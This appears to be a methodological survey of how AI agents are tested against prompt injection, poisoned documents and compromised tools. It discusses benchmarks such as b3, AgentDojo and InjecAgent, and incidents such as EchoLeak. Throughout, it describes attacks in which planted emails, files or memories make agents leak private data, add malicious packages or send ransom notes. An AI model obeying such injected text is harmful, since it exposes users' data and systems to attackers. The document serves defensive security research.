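# Testing AI agents with injected text: when a prompt can stand in for a compromised tool or a poisoned knowledge base

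## What is an attack on an agent, and what does a prompt-level test put in its place?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as email, search or code execution. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it may be able to steer it, because the model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, dates the discovery of this weakness to 2022, the year the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection".

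Security testers measure the danger in two ways. In a full-system test, they plant the malicious text, called the payload, in an inbox or on a web page as an attacker would, run the whole agent, and check whether the attack achieves its goal. In a prompt-level test, they write the payload straight into the model's input and score the reply, without attacking the surrounding system. A prompt-level test takes much less effort, and it is useful to the extent that its result predicts what a full-system test would find.

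### How an agent runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program combines its own instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final answer.

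Everything the model receives in one such call is its context: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, earlier messages, the definitions of the available tools and the results of past tool calls. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a pair of functions. The backbone model *m*, the language model that makes the agent's decisions, turns the context at step *t* into an output, O(t) = m(C(t)). Ordinary software *f* then parses that output, runs any tool the model asked for and builds the next context, C(t+1) = f(O(t), C(t), t). The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex resends the whole history each time, until the history grows too long and the program replaces it with a shorter version. Anything that influences the model's next step must therefore be in the context when the model is called.

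In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and material from a document store as somewhere in between. But the model processes all of these as a single sequence in one context, with only textual markers between the parts.

Many agents depend on document stores. An inbox or a company's files will not fit into a model's context, so the program looks up the relevant pieces and inserts only those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) formalises a version in which an encoder turns the request and every stored entry into vectors, and the program takes the K entries closest to the request. K is usually small. A stored text that never ranks among the top K for anything a user asks,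 which McHugh calls "a dud", has no effect on the model, however it is worded.

### From planted message to harm

Suppose an employee has an email assistant that can search her mailbox and send messages, and she asks it to summarise the messages about the second-quarter budget. One stored message, from an outsider, mentions the budget but also includes an instruction for the assistant to send private figures to an outside address. This is close to a standard example in the field. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) both use an email that makes an assistant forward private mail.

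Nothing happens when the attacker sends the message. It sits in the mailbox, perhaps for weeks, and the attacker can't control what the employee will ask or when. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks through memory and retrieval typically have this delay between planting and effect.

Delivery is the moment when the payload enters the context. Here it happens when the employee makes her request and the search results include the outsider's message. Delivery can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a spam filter removing the message, other messages matching the budget search better, or the assistant searching for the wrong words.

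The next stage is hijack. After reading the payload, the model starts to do what the attacker wants, here by requesting a call to the send-mail tool. It might instead summarise the odd message along with the rest, or warn the employee about it.

An attack is complete only when the harm occurs, which here means that the correct figures are sent to the address the attacker chose. A model that tries to send them can still fail, either because it copies a number wrong or because the employee clicks "no" in a confirmation window.

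At least one commercial product has had a flaw of this kind. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in *EchoLeak*, the attacker sends one email, and an employee's later question pulls that email into Copilot's context. Copilot's answer then contains a web address with internal data written into it, and the employee's software automatically fetches the address, which sends the data to the attacker. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack depended entirely on how other programs displayed its answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and reported no known attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT's research agent read a malicious message in a Gmail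 inbox. In that case the outgoing request came from the provider's side, where the victim's own monitoring could miss it.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants wrote emails to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. Under one per cent of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the main phase got through all the stages. Of these submissions, 362,000 reached the set of retrieved emails, about 180,000 escaped the contest's detectors, 7,200 of those led the model to call the send-mail tool, and 3,000 produced a message with the right address and content. The contest's design accounts for much of the high retrieval figure, because in two of the four difficulty levels the organisers always put the attacker's email into the context.

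### Names for the attacks, and for the score

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the request. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material that the agent reads while working for somebody else. Zhang and colleagues give the two nearly the same formula. The attacker's string joins the user's prompt in the direct case and a tool result in the indirect case, and either attack succeeds if the agent performs the malicious action. The similar formulas obscure the fact that the user is the attacker in a direct injection but usually the victim in an indirect one.

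A tool is compromised when an attacker controls its code, its description or what it returns. The description and the returned text end up in the model's context, but the code doesn't have to, and a tool with malicious code can do damage that never appears there.

Knowledge poisoning means planting false or malicious text in a document store or memory from which the agent retrieves. The text may contain an instruction, but a false statement can be enough. These categories overlap. The outsider's email is an indirect injection if classified by what its text does, and it is also knowledge poisoning if the mailbox counts as a store. It is a tool compromise only if that term is broad enough to cover controlling part of what a tool returns, since the search tool itself works as its makers intended.

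The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack trials that the tester counts as successful, but testers define success differently. The judge model in *Divide and Inject* (2026) may record a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action on the right target, so reading the payload is not enough. The scoring prompt in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts any step toward the attacker's goal. An assistant that opens the send-mail tool and then stops has therefore resisted the attack under the first rule but not the second. An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows whether it measures delivery, hijack or completion.

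### Five ways to test the same attack

To find out whether the budget email is dangerous, a tester can choose how much of the attack to reproduce, from a single model call to a complete run of the agent.

| Test | What the tester fixes by hand | What the tester leaves to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Payload pasted into a user message | The whole context, with the payload in the user's voice | Whether the model obeys |
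| Reconstructed context, payload in its proper channel | The conversation so far, the tool call and its result | Whether the model obeys text from a tool result |
| Simulated tools that return the payload | The contents of a toy mailbox and the place of the payload in it | Which tools the model calls, and how it acts over several steps |
| Live environment, starting at the poisoned page | The agent's starting point | Hijack, and whether the agent can finish the harmful task in working software |
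| Full run from the user's request | The planted message, the request and the other contents of the mailbox | Delivery, hijack and completion |

The crudest prompt-level test is the pasted message, in which the tester types the request and the malicious instruction into one box and reads the answer. The payload is certain to reach the model, but it enters the context by the wrong route, or channel. As Bazinska and colleagues observe, the model treats text that arrives this way as coming from the user, so obeying it is arguably correct behavior.

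To fix this, a tester can write out the context as it would look just after the search tool had returned the outsider's email, and then ask the model for its next output. The "threat snapshots" of Bazinska and colleagues do this, and *InjecAgent* (2024) similarly inserts the attacker's instruction into a template of a tool's response. Shi and colleagues, who test Google's Gemini models, invent conversations of up to ten turns that contain a private item such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of the last email, which contains the payload. They count a success only if the model calls the sending function with the attacker's address and the private item. They state that they always assume the worst case, in which the agent has retrieved the malicious content, and that they test the model without the guardrails that surround it in Google's products. The score is therefore a hijack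 rate, with a fairly strict definition of a hijack.

Tests with simulated tools restore the agent's loop of calling tools and reading their results. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the mailbox, calendar and cloud drive are simulated in software, and the agent decides which tools to call. A function then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal has been achieved, so the test can measure completion, though only in a simplified environment. Delivery depends only partly on the agent's choices, because the designers know which tool calls each task requires and place the payload in data that those calls will fetch. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) controls delivery more tightly by adding the payload to the output of one chosen tool in a known sequence.

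In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) test agents on working software, using a virtual computer connected to copies of a web forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In most of their trials, a prepared series of actions first takes the agent to the page with the payload. They did this because GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, often failed to find the page, and failing to reach the payload doesn't show that an agent would resist it. The setup distinguishes fairly well between hijacking the agent and completing the attack. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92 per cent of cases and achieved it in 66 per cent. For the budget example, the equivalent would be a real mail program already open at the outsider's message.

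Liao and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tasks from the initial state, where the agent has to navigate on its own. In the email case, the agent starts with the employee's request and a mailbox of many messages, and its search may or may not return the planted one. Even here, the tester chooses things that no attacker controls, such as what the employee asks and how many other messages mention the budget. A different mailbox could give a different delivery rate.

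### What the scores have in common

Completion requires a hijack and a hijack requires delivery, so the probability of harm splits into factors:

P(harm) = P(delivery) × P(hijack, given delivery) × P(completion, given hijack)

A full run estimates the left-hand side for the situations the tester has set up. A live test that starts at the poisoned page estimates the product of the last two factors. A reconstructed context estimates only the middle factor, and only for the contexts the tester wrote. The pasted message estimates the chance that the model obeys its user, which may not be close to the middle factor.

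The gap can even change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose one agent retrieves a tenth of the planted payloads and follows half of those it reads, while another retrieves six tenths and follows a fifth. If following a payload always causes harm, 5 per cent of attacks on the first agent cause harm, compared with 12 per cent on the second. A test on reconstructed contexts would rank the second agent as safer because that agent follows a smaller share of the payloads it reads.

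It is also unsafe to estimate each factor in a separate experiment and multiply the results, unless every experiment uses the same payloads. In the contest of Abdelnabi and colleagues, the model called the send-mail tool in about 19 per cent of the attempts that the detectors caught and in 4 per cent of those they missed. The wordings that most influenced the model were also easier to detect, so a payload tuned to maximise hijacking may not represent the payloads that get delivered.

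## Why might injected text stand in for a compromised tool or a poisoned document?

When an email assistant searches a mailbox and one of the results contains an outsider's instruction, the backbone model receives a string of text. A tester can put the same string in a file and send it to the model. The model has no separate view of the mailbox, the search tool or the outsider, so it can't tell the test from the attack. Bazinska and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use this to test models without building the agents around them. The argument is sound, but it establishes less than it first seems to.

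### Rebuilding the moment of attack

The formalism separates the model *m* from the ordinary software around it. That software includes an input processor, which turns the user's request into the first context; the processing function, which runs tools and builds each new context; a stopping condition, which determines whether the loop continues; and a response processor, which formats the final answer. Since the model keeps nothing between calls, this software can affect its output at step *t* only through the context C(t).

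Commercial services cache the earlier part of a conversation between calls to avoid processing it again, but the model still counts as stateless. Bazinska and colleagues argue that statelessness is a conceptual claim, since anyone could modify such a model to take the full context every time without changing its behavior. This is clearly right for a cache, which saves computation and adds no information.

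A threat snapshot describes one call under attack. It states what the agent is for and how it reached its present state, and it includes the full clean context C(t). It also has an insertion function, which takes an attack text *a* and the clean context and returns a poisoned context, and a scoring function, which takes the model's output and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the attack achieved its objective. The whole test fits on one line:

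result = score( m( insert(a, C(t)) ) )

For example, a coding assistant might read a project's rules file before it writes or reviews code, and an attacker who can alter that file might want the assistant to add a malicious package to the project. To test this, the tester writes out the context just before the model's next output, including the tool definitions, the messages, the code files and a gap where the rules file belongs. The insertion function puts the attacker's version of the file into the gap. The tester then calls the model, and the scoring function checks whether the output adds the package or contains a plan to add it.

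The snapshot leaves out how the attacker tampered with the rules file. The team may have downloaded it from a public repository, or somebody may have broken into a developer's account. Both routes produce the same context, so one snapshot covers both. The same reasoning applies to a weather tool with a doctored description and to a false entry in an assistant's memory.

The scoring function matters more than the formal definitions suggest. Bazinska and colleagues define an exploit as an inserted attack that makes the output differ from the output under normal operation. Taken literally, this definition is too weak for a model that samples its words at random, because two runs on the same clean context will usually differ too. The tester needs to know whether the attack makes a particular harmful output more likely, and the answer depends on how the scoring function recognises that output.

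### What identical contexts guarantee

Suppose a real attack leaves the agent with a context C at some call, and a tester writes out a context C′ that matches it token for token. If the model, its sampling settings and any filters that the provider wraps around it are also the same, then for every possible output

P(output | C′) = P(output | C)

A model's next output depends only on the model and its input, so identical input gives the same distribution over that output whether the text came from a hacked server, a forged web page or the tester's keyboard.

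A single sample from that distribution can still mislead. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed runs from the AgentDojo simulation up to the step at which the agent first reads the payload. They checked that each rebuilt prompt was byte-identical to the logged one, then let the agent continue from there several times. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, 91 per cent of the variance in outcomes lay between different contexts, so the context almost entirely determined whether the agent would comply. With reasoning switched on, the share fell to 62 per cent. Among the reasoning agents they tested, two runs from an identical context disagreed in up to 35 per cent of cases. These results are consistent with statelessness, because each context still has a definite probability of leading to compliance, but one call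 is a poor estimate of that probability. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, finding the more likely outcome with 90 per cent probability took 3 to 11 runs per task on three of the four task suites.

The equality also covers only one output. Later steps depend on the processing function and the environment it acts in. Jia and colleagues therefore also replay the recorded tool calls, which puts the simulated bank or mailbox into the state it had in the original run. Once the context, the software and the environment all match, the equality holds for the rest of the run, because at each step the same distribution of outputs passes through the same processing function and gives the same distribution of next contexts.

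A threat snapshot restores only the context. This may matter little for a poisoned document, which does not change after the agent has read it. But an attacker who has compromised a tool controls part of the processing function and can make the tool return something new at the next call, depending on what the agent has just asked for. The snapshot reproduces the model's reaction to the tool's latest message but not the rest of the exchange.

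### Attacks that take several steps

Bazinska and colleagues argue that the same method works for longer attacks. Because each model call receives its full context, a tester can break a multi-step attack into a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. Their first example is the Crescendo attack, which leads a chatbot towards forbidden content through a series of increasingly pointed questions. They divide one such conversation into three snapshots and, in the later ones, fix the chatbot's earlier replies to what it would probably have said during a successful attack. Their second example is a trading system in which a research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent with more privileges buys and sells based on those reports. One snapshot tests whether malicious web text can place a chosen string in the report, and another tests whether an attack inside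 a report can make the trading agent buy.

The decomposition works as a way of describing an attack, but combining the scores is difficult. Bazinska and colleagues propose taking the lowest score in the chain. They call this a lower bound on the compound risk because the chain captures only some of the ways an attack could succeed.

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success cannot exceed that of its least likely step. The minimum rule, which uses the chance of that step, therefore gives an upper bound for any one chain, not a lower bound. Suppose the malicious web text gets into the report 60 per cent of the time, and a report containing the attack triggers a purchase 50 per cent of the time. The chain succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, but the minimum rule gives 50 per cent. Other routes to the same harm could lift the total above 50 per cent, but they may not.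 The rule is easier to defend where an attacker can retry a failed step without penalty, as a chatbot user often can.

*SynChain* (2026) models a comparable case, in which attacks on computer-use agents work only if malicious content survives from one subtask to the next until it triggers. The model multiplies the probabilities of success at each step, so every extra subtask lowers the overall rate. The attacks succeed about 98 per cent of the time when there is no intermediate step, but success collapses in chains of more than three subtasks. Testing only the triggering step would therefore overstate how often the attack succeeds in longer chains.

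An attack may also fail to carry over from one step to the next. In the trading example, Bazinska and colleagues assume that if one string from the web text can reach the report, any attack can, though they acknowledge that a more thorough test would try various strings. A research agent might well copy a product name into its report but paraphrase a paragraph of instructions into something harmless.

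### The factor that a prompt-level test estimates

The chance of harm is the product of the chances of delivery, hijack and completion, and a prompt-level test estimates only the chance of hijack. That estimate is an average over the contexts the tester chose to write. If a payload hijacks a model in 60 per cent of short conversations and 10 per cent of long ones, a tester who writes equal numbers of each will report 35 per cent. But if nine in ten real deliveries happen in long conversations, the true hijack rate is 15 per cent, even though the tester reproduced each context perfectly.

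Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their tests of Gemini. They define the ideal attack as the one with the highest expected success over the true distribution of users' requests and private data. That distribution is unknown, so they use an invented one. For each scenario, they wrote 2,000 prompts with different conversation histories and private information but the same user request. The resulting average therefore doesn't cover variation in the request itself.

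Some attacks need more factors. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies documents that trick an assistant into storing a false memory about its user. Delivery then has two parts, because the assistant must write the memory in one conversation and retrieve it in a later one. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the assistant writes a memory from a document, retrieves that same memory for a later request, and uses it harmfully in handling that request. This is stricter than multiplying three separate averages, because a memory that is easy to plant may be hard to retrieve.

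Even when complete runs are available, the line between hijack and completion depends on the judging method. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applies two methods to the same 14,560 runs of an agent. The first and second methods give similar rates of full success, 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0 and 7.3 per cent. If either outcome counts as a hijack, 73 per cent of hijacks end in completion by the first method and 42 per cent by the second.

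For a prompt-level score to stand in for the result of a real attack, then, four premises have to hold:

1. The attack acts only through the context. A tool whose code quietly copies files does its damage without the model reading a word about it.
2. The payload is delivered. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, moving the payload one turn later meant that the agent never met it in another three or four of the 20 scenarios.
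3. The test context matches the real one in every respect that affects the model's behavior. When Jia and colleagues changed only the place of the tool definitions in the prompt, the share of banking attacks that succeeded fell from 48 to 29 per cent.
4. The scored response leads to the harm. Shi and colleagues assume that an external system will execute any function call the model generates.

The statelessness argument supports none of these premises. It applies only if the contexts are the same, which depends on the test and the system. Bazinska and colleagues concede part of this when they write that a snapshot can model a poisoned document's effect on the model but cannot quantify how likely a given system is to retrieve it.

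Contexts are especially hard to match when a study compares many models. The usual method gives every model the same conversation history, including replies and tool calls that another model wrote. Jia and colleagues list this as a limitation, since most of their agents continued from histories that Qwen3-8B produced without reasoning. Sharing one history makes the comparison controlled, but it also means testing some models in situations they might never have reached on their own.

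### How the safer-looking model can be the more dangerous one

Differences in delivery between agents can reverse a ranking based on hijack rates, and so can differences in completion. If two models run in the same agent, with the same mailbox and the same planted message, delivery is equal and doesn't affect the comparison.

| | Hijacked, given delivery | Completes the attack, given a hijack | Harm, given delivery |
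|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Model B | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Attacks on Model B cause harm more often than attacks on Model A, even though a prompt-level test would rank Model B as safer because it follows the payload less often. Model A is hijacked about 1.7 times as often as Model B, but once hijacked, Model B usually completes the attack, and does so about 2.7 times as often as Model A. At these completion rates, the prompt-level ranking would be right only if Model A were hijacked more than 2.7 times as often as Model B.

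The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible wherever the attack is difficult to carry out. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes an attack that asks an agent to email the five largest files in a user's cloud drive to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom note. A model that loses its place halfway through has been hijacked, even though it doesn't complete the attack. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking this kind of incompetence for security. The protection also disappears when the model improves. If a new version of Model A were hijacked just as often but completed 80 per cent of the attacks that hijacked it, harm would rise from 15 to 40 per cent with no change in the prompt-level score.

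The problem mostly goes away in some comparisons. A developer who tests one agent before and after adding a warning to its system prompt can often assume that the warning barely changes delivery or completion. Those unknown factors then cancel, so a drop in the hijack rate means a proportional drop in harm.

### When the hijack rate is an upper bound

Even if nobody knows the delivery and completion rates, neither can exceed 1, so P(harm) ≤ P(hijack, given delivery). If a payload hijacks a model in 5 per cent of trials, it should cause harm in at most 5 per cent of attacks. This upper bound is probably the most useful thing a cautious developer can get from a prompt-level score, since it holds however well or badly the rest of the system works.

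However, injected text can stand in for these attacks only if testers measure the hijack rate with the payloads the attacker will use, in the contexts where they will arrive, and count every route to the harm as a hijack. A scoring function that checks only for a call to the send-mail tool would miss an answer that leaks the same data through a web address.

The bound is most likely to fail when the payload is weak. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the user tasks and holding others back. On the held-back tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. These were simulated full runs, but the same problem applies to tests with injected text. A tester who treated 11 per cent as a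 ceiling would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability, because the low figure reflected a weak attack.

An unpersuasive context has the same effect. In the experiment on where the tool definitions go, the model complied in 48 per cent of runs when the prompt had its normal layout. A tester who happened to use the unusual layout would have taken 29 per cent as the limit.

Counting only the first response also sets the ceiling too low. *PIPETTE* (2026) sets out formally how a payload that enters through one tool result contaminates every later context in the run. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of complying at each of five calls, and the chances are independent, it complies at least once in 41 per cent of runs. The chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, but delayed compliance does occur. In the banking tasks of Jia and colleagues, only 29 per cent of the runs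 that eventually complied did so in the step where the agent first read the payload. In the tasks set in the messaging program Slack, 66 per cent did. A test that stopped after one response would have recorded the remaining runs as safe.

Attackers can also try again. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, average success rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80 per cent, which suggests that some of the attacks hardly ever work, even with many repeats. The success rate for a single attempt can therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker, and an average across attacks is a poor predictor of how much persistence will help.

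Published claims about bounds should be read with these conditions in mind. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each scenario supplied a conversation with one marked gap for the payload. Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, more than a real attacker would usually know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an "upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability".

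That is a fair description of the attackers' advantages, but it is less convincing as a description of the success rates, which run from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all attempts, including beginners' failed experiments, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if it also stayed hidden from the user. A real attacker would send the best text found so far and might not care whether anybody noticed afterwards.

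Bazinska and colleagues say that their single-step tests establish a lower bound on system security, because models that are weak in a single step will also be weak over several. A lower bound on security means that the real system is at least as safe as the test suggests, but their reason implies that it is at least as vulnerable. The inequality above supports the literal claim when the payloads and contexts match, but repeated attempts and repeated exposure can make the system more vulnerable than the test suggests. A tester who doesn't know which effect is larger in a given system can't say whether the true risk is higher or lower than the score.

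### The practical case

Prompt-level testing has practical as well as theoretical appeal, because full-system tests take a lot of resources and their failures are hard to interpret. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, gives an example. The agent is a research assistant that searches a document collection and the web, summarises what it finds and refines the summary into a report. A tester poisons one document so that the report will contain a malicious link. The document has to score well in the search, pass a second ranking step and then influence the model that writes the summary. If no link appears in the report, the tester doesn't know whether the model ignored the instruction or never saw it because the search or the ranking step dropped the document.

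The remedy in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* is to insert the malicious text between the search and the summary, as though the search had returned it. This works like a unit test, in which a programmer checks one component by feeding it a chosen input. It also spares the tester from crafting a document that the search will reliably find, and from redoing that work whenever the search settings change. Many automated methods for finding strong payloads try very large numbers of variants, and a research agent that works through several rounds of searching and writing is too slow and expensive to run that many times.

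Injecting text can also give researchers enough trials to study the later stages of an attack. Pulipaka and colleagues wanted to know what assistants do with false memories once they have them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 200 documents meant to plant memories about tools and actions succeeded only 15 times. Fifteen cases are too few to learn much about later behavior, and a study run only from end to end would mostly have measured the failure to plant memories. So they supplied the memories directly for the later stages, which gave every model a similar number of trials, and reported the end-to-end rates separately.

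Injected text also lets a developer test a wider range of attacks. Testing a poisoned tool description, a corrupted memory and a planted court filing in full would require a working plug-in, a memory system and a document store, while a prompt-level test requires only three pieces of text. This let Bazinska and colleagues compare 34 models across ten applications. The text also stays the same over time, so when a tester gives it to a new model, any change in the score beyond sampling noise comes from the model.

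Lakera, where most of that benchmark's authors work, goes further and overstates the case by calling simulations of full agents "too complex to reproduce or scale". These simulations take more resources to run than single calls, but outsiders can reproduce them. CAISI reran AgentDojo and extended it with new attacks, though its staff spent several days fixing bugs and making improvements. Jia and colleagues sampled more than 18,000 runs from the same simulation.

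A prompt-level test also separates the model's faults from ordinary software faults. If an agent writes a malicious script into a web page and the page runs it, writing the script is a model fault and running it is a software fault. A full-system score combines the two. A company choosing between models wants to know about the model fault, and it can fix the software fault whichever model it buys. In practice the separation is incomplete, as Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge. Calls to a commercial model usually pass through the provider's own filters, while an open model runs without them, so a comparison between the two compares a protected system with a model alone.

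A tester can keep some of these benefits while still running the whole agent. In the research assistant, the inserted text goes into a running system, and later stages process the model's response to it. Across 2,310 such runs, which included attacks typed in by the user, the average risk score for text inserted into search results fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the finished report. For malicious requests from the user, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. Stopping the test at the first summary would have more than doubled the estimated risk to the report's reader from poisoned search results, but barely changed the estimate for the user's own requests.

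## How are prompt-level tests built, and what do their scores count?

Bazinska and colleagues built the backbone breaker benchmark (b3) from their threat snapshots, each of which tests one model call under attack. It gives every model a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The score's meaning depends on who wrote the attacks, which attacks the researchers kept and how they graded the responses.

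### From 194,331 attacks to 210

The benchmark has ten invented applications. In the first six, the payload sits in something the agent reads: a travel website, the description of a weather tool, an entry in a chatbot's memory, a company report, a file of coding rules or a court filing. In the other four, the attacker is the user, who might try to make a cycling-coach application reveal its confidential system prompt. The overall score weights all ten equally, so 40 per cent of it covers neither compromised tools nor poisoned documents. Testers can also score the first six separately, which is more relevant to those attacks.

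Each application comes with three levels of defence. The first has a system prompt with minimal security instructions. The second has a more detailed prompt and, in some applications, more harmless material around the payload. The third uses the minimal prompt again but also has the model under test act as a judge, so its score at that level depends on both how well it spots attacks and how well it resists them. Ten applications at three levels make 30 snapshots.

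Bazinska and colleagues collected the attacks through a game, Gandalf Agent Breaker. They recruited 947 people for a closed trial and randomly assigned each player to one of seven models. Players saw a description of the application and the attacker's goal, and they received a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt. A score above 75 let them move on to a harder level. Real attackers rarely get this kind of feedback. For example, someone who plants a false court filing may never learn how close it came to working.

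The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935, or 5.6 per cent, scored above 75. The researchers ran each of these successful attacks against all seven models, averaged the results, and kept the seven strongest for every application at every level. That left 210, about one in a thousand of the attacks submitted.

To score a new model, they insert each application's 21 attacks into all three of its levels and repeat every call five times. The model's vulnerability score is the average grade across the resulting 3,150 responses.

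### What the score measures

The grading gives partial credit. For the cycling coach, the scoring function finds what share of the system prompt's words appear in the output in the right order, and rescales the result so that an overlap of a tenth or less counts as zero. An output with half the words in order scores 0.44. In another test, an attacker wants to trick a legal assistant into emailing protected witness details. The function there averages two match scores, one for the email address and one for the message body. An email that goes to the attacker but contains none of the expected text would score 0.5.

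An average of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the attacks succeeded completely or that all of them half succeeded. For the legal assistant, this could be the difference between leaking witness details in half of all trials and never leaking them. Because the score is not a probability, it cannot directly replace the hijack rate in the harm formula. Anyone who wants a hijack rate has to go back to the individual responses and decide how good a match counts as a hijack. Even that rate would not measure completion, because no tool runs and no email leaves the system. The function examines text written by the model in seven applications and the contents of a tool call the model requested in the other three.

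The meaning of a score also depends on which attacks were selected. The chosen 210 have a mean score of 0.56 across models and levels, compared with 0.18 for the attacks that Bazinska and colleagues released, so a vulnerability score of 0.2 might be excellent on the first set but ordinary on the second. They withheld the strongest attacks to limit misuse, which also makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. An outsider who runs the benchmark with the released attacks should therefore expect much lower scores than the published ones, even for the same models.

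Choosing attacks by their average strength also favours texts that work on almost any model. An attack that always succeeded against one of the seven models and never against the other six would average only 0.14. It would have little chance of being selected, even though an attacker who knew that a product used that one model would want it. So b3 measures how a model responds to strong attacks that transfer widely. It doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use, where many will be weaker, or how much a dedicated attacker could achieve against one model. CAISI's success with attacks developed specially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that such an attacker can do much better than b3's scores indicate.

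Bazinska and colleagues compute the benchmark's confidence intervals by resampling the repeated responses while holding the attacks and applications fixed. The intervals therefore show only how much a score might move if somebody ran the same attacks again. They leave out how much it would move if a different group of players had written the attacks, which is probably the larger source of error.

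### What b3 found, and how stable the ranking is

Bazinska and colleagues scored 34 models, most from 2025, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best overall. Most models that let the user switch step-by-step reasoning on or off had lower vulnerability scores with it on, which contradicts the conclusions of an earlier public attack contest. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which were more vulnerable with reasoning on.

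Model size had no meaningful effect on security when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, larger models did modestly better, mostly because the smallest models did badly. Newer and more capable models were generally more secure, but the two with the highest scores on an index of agent abilities, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now. The finding about size is likely to last longer because it compares models within the same families.

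The benchmark's designers checked how much the ranking depended on their choices. They tried using three times as many attacks, balancing the attacks across the seven models in the game, leaving out attacks that players had written against the model being scored, and counting only the best attack on each snapshot. The ranking stayed mostly the same under all of these changes. Leaving out attacks written against the scored model did not change it at all, which is good evidence that the seven models from the game were not at a disadvantage.

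Two further checks changed more. Bazinska and colleagues wrote ten new applications with similar channels and goals, and had GPT-4.1 adapt the players' attacks to them. The resulting ranking correlated with the original at 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they had GPT-4.1 adapt the attacks back to the original applications, the correlation fell to 0.57. Rewriting the attacks twice therefore changed the ranking more than replacing the applications did. They conclude that good attacks matter more than the exact choice of applications, which seems right.

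But they also report that about 97 per cent of random rankings would have correlations below 0.75, and about 90 per cent below 0.57. These percentages fit a comparison of about seven models. With 34 models, fewer than one random ranking in a thousand would reach 0.57. The two checks therefore probably covered only a small part of the table, and are weaker evidence of stability than the correlations suggest.

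These checks all vary parts of b3 itself. They don't compare its ranking with results from running the same models inside complete agents, so even a perfectly stable ranking could be wrong about which agent is safer to deploy.

### Other ways of inserting the payload

*InjecAgent*, published in March 2024, uses ready-made tool results. It pairs each of 17 user requests, such as a question about a dentist's reviews, with a template of the tool's answer. Each template has a gap in a field that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of a review but not its star rating. Inserting each of 62 attacker instructions into each gap gives 1,054 tests.

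The model's context already contains the tool call that looks up the reviews, so the model does not choose to make it. The context also includes a line of reasoning written by GPT-3.5, which is the same for every tested model. *InjecAgent* is therefore a test on reconstructed contexts, although Bazinska and colleagues list it among simulations of full agents. An attack succeeds if the model's output contains a call to the harmful tool. In data-theft attacks, GPT-4 then generates fictitious stolen data, which the tested model must also send to the attacker.

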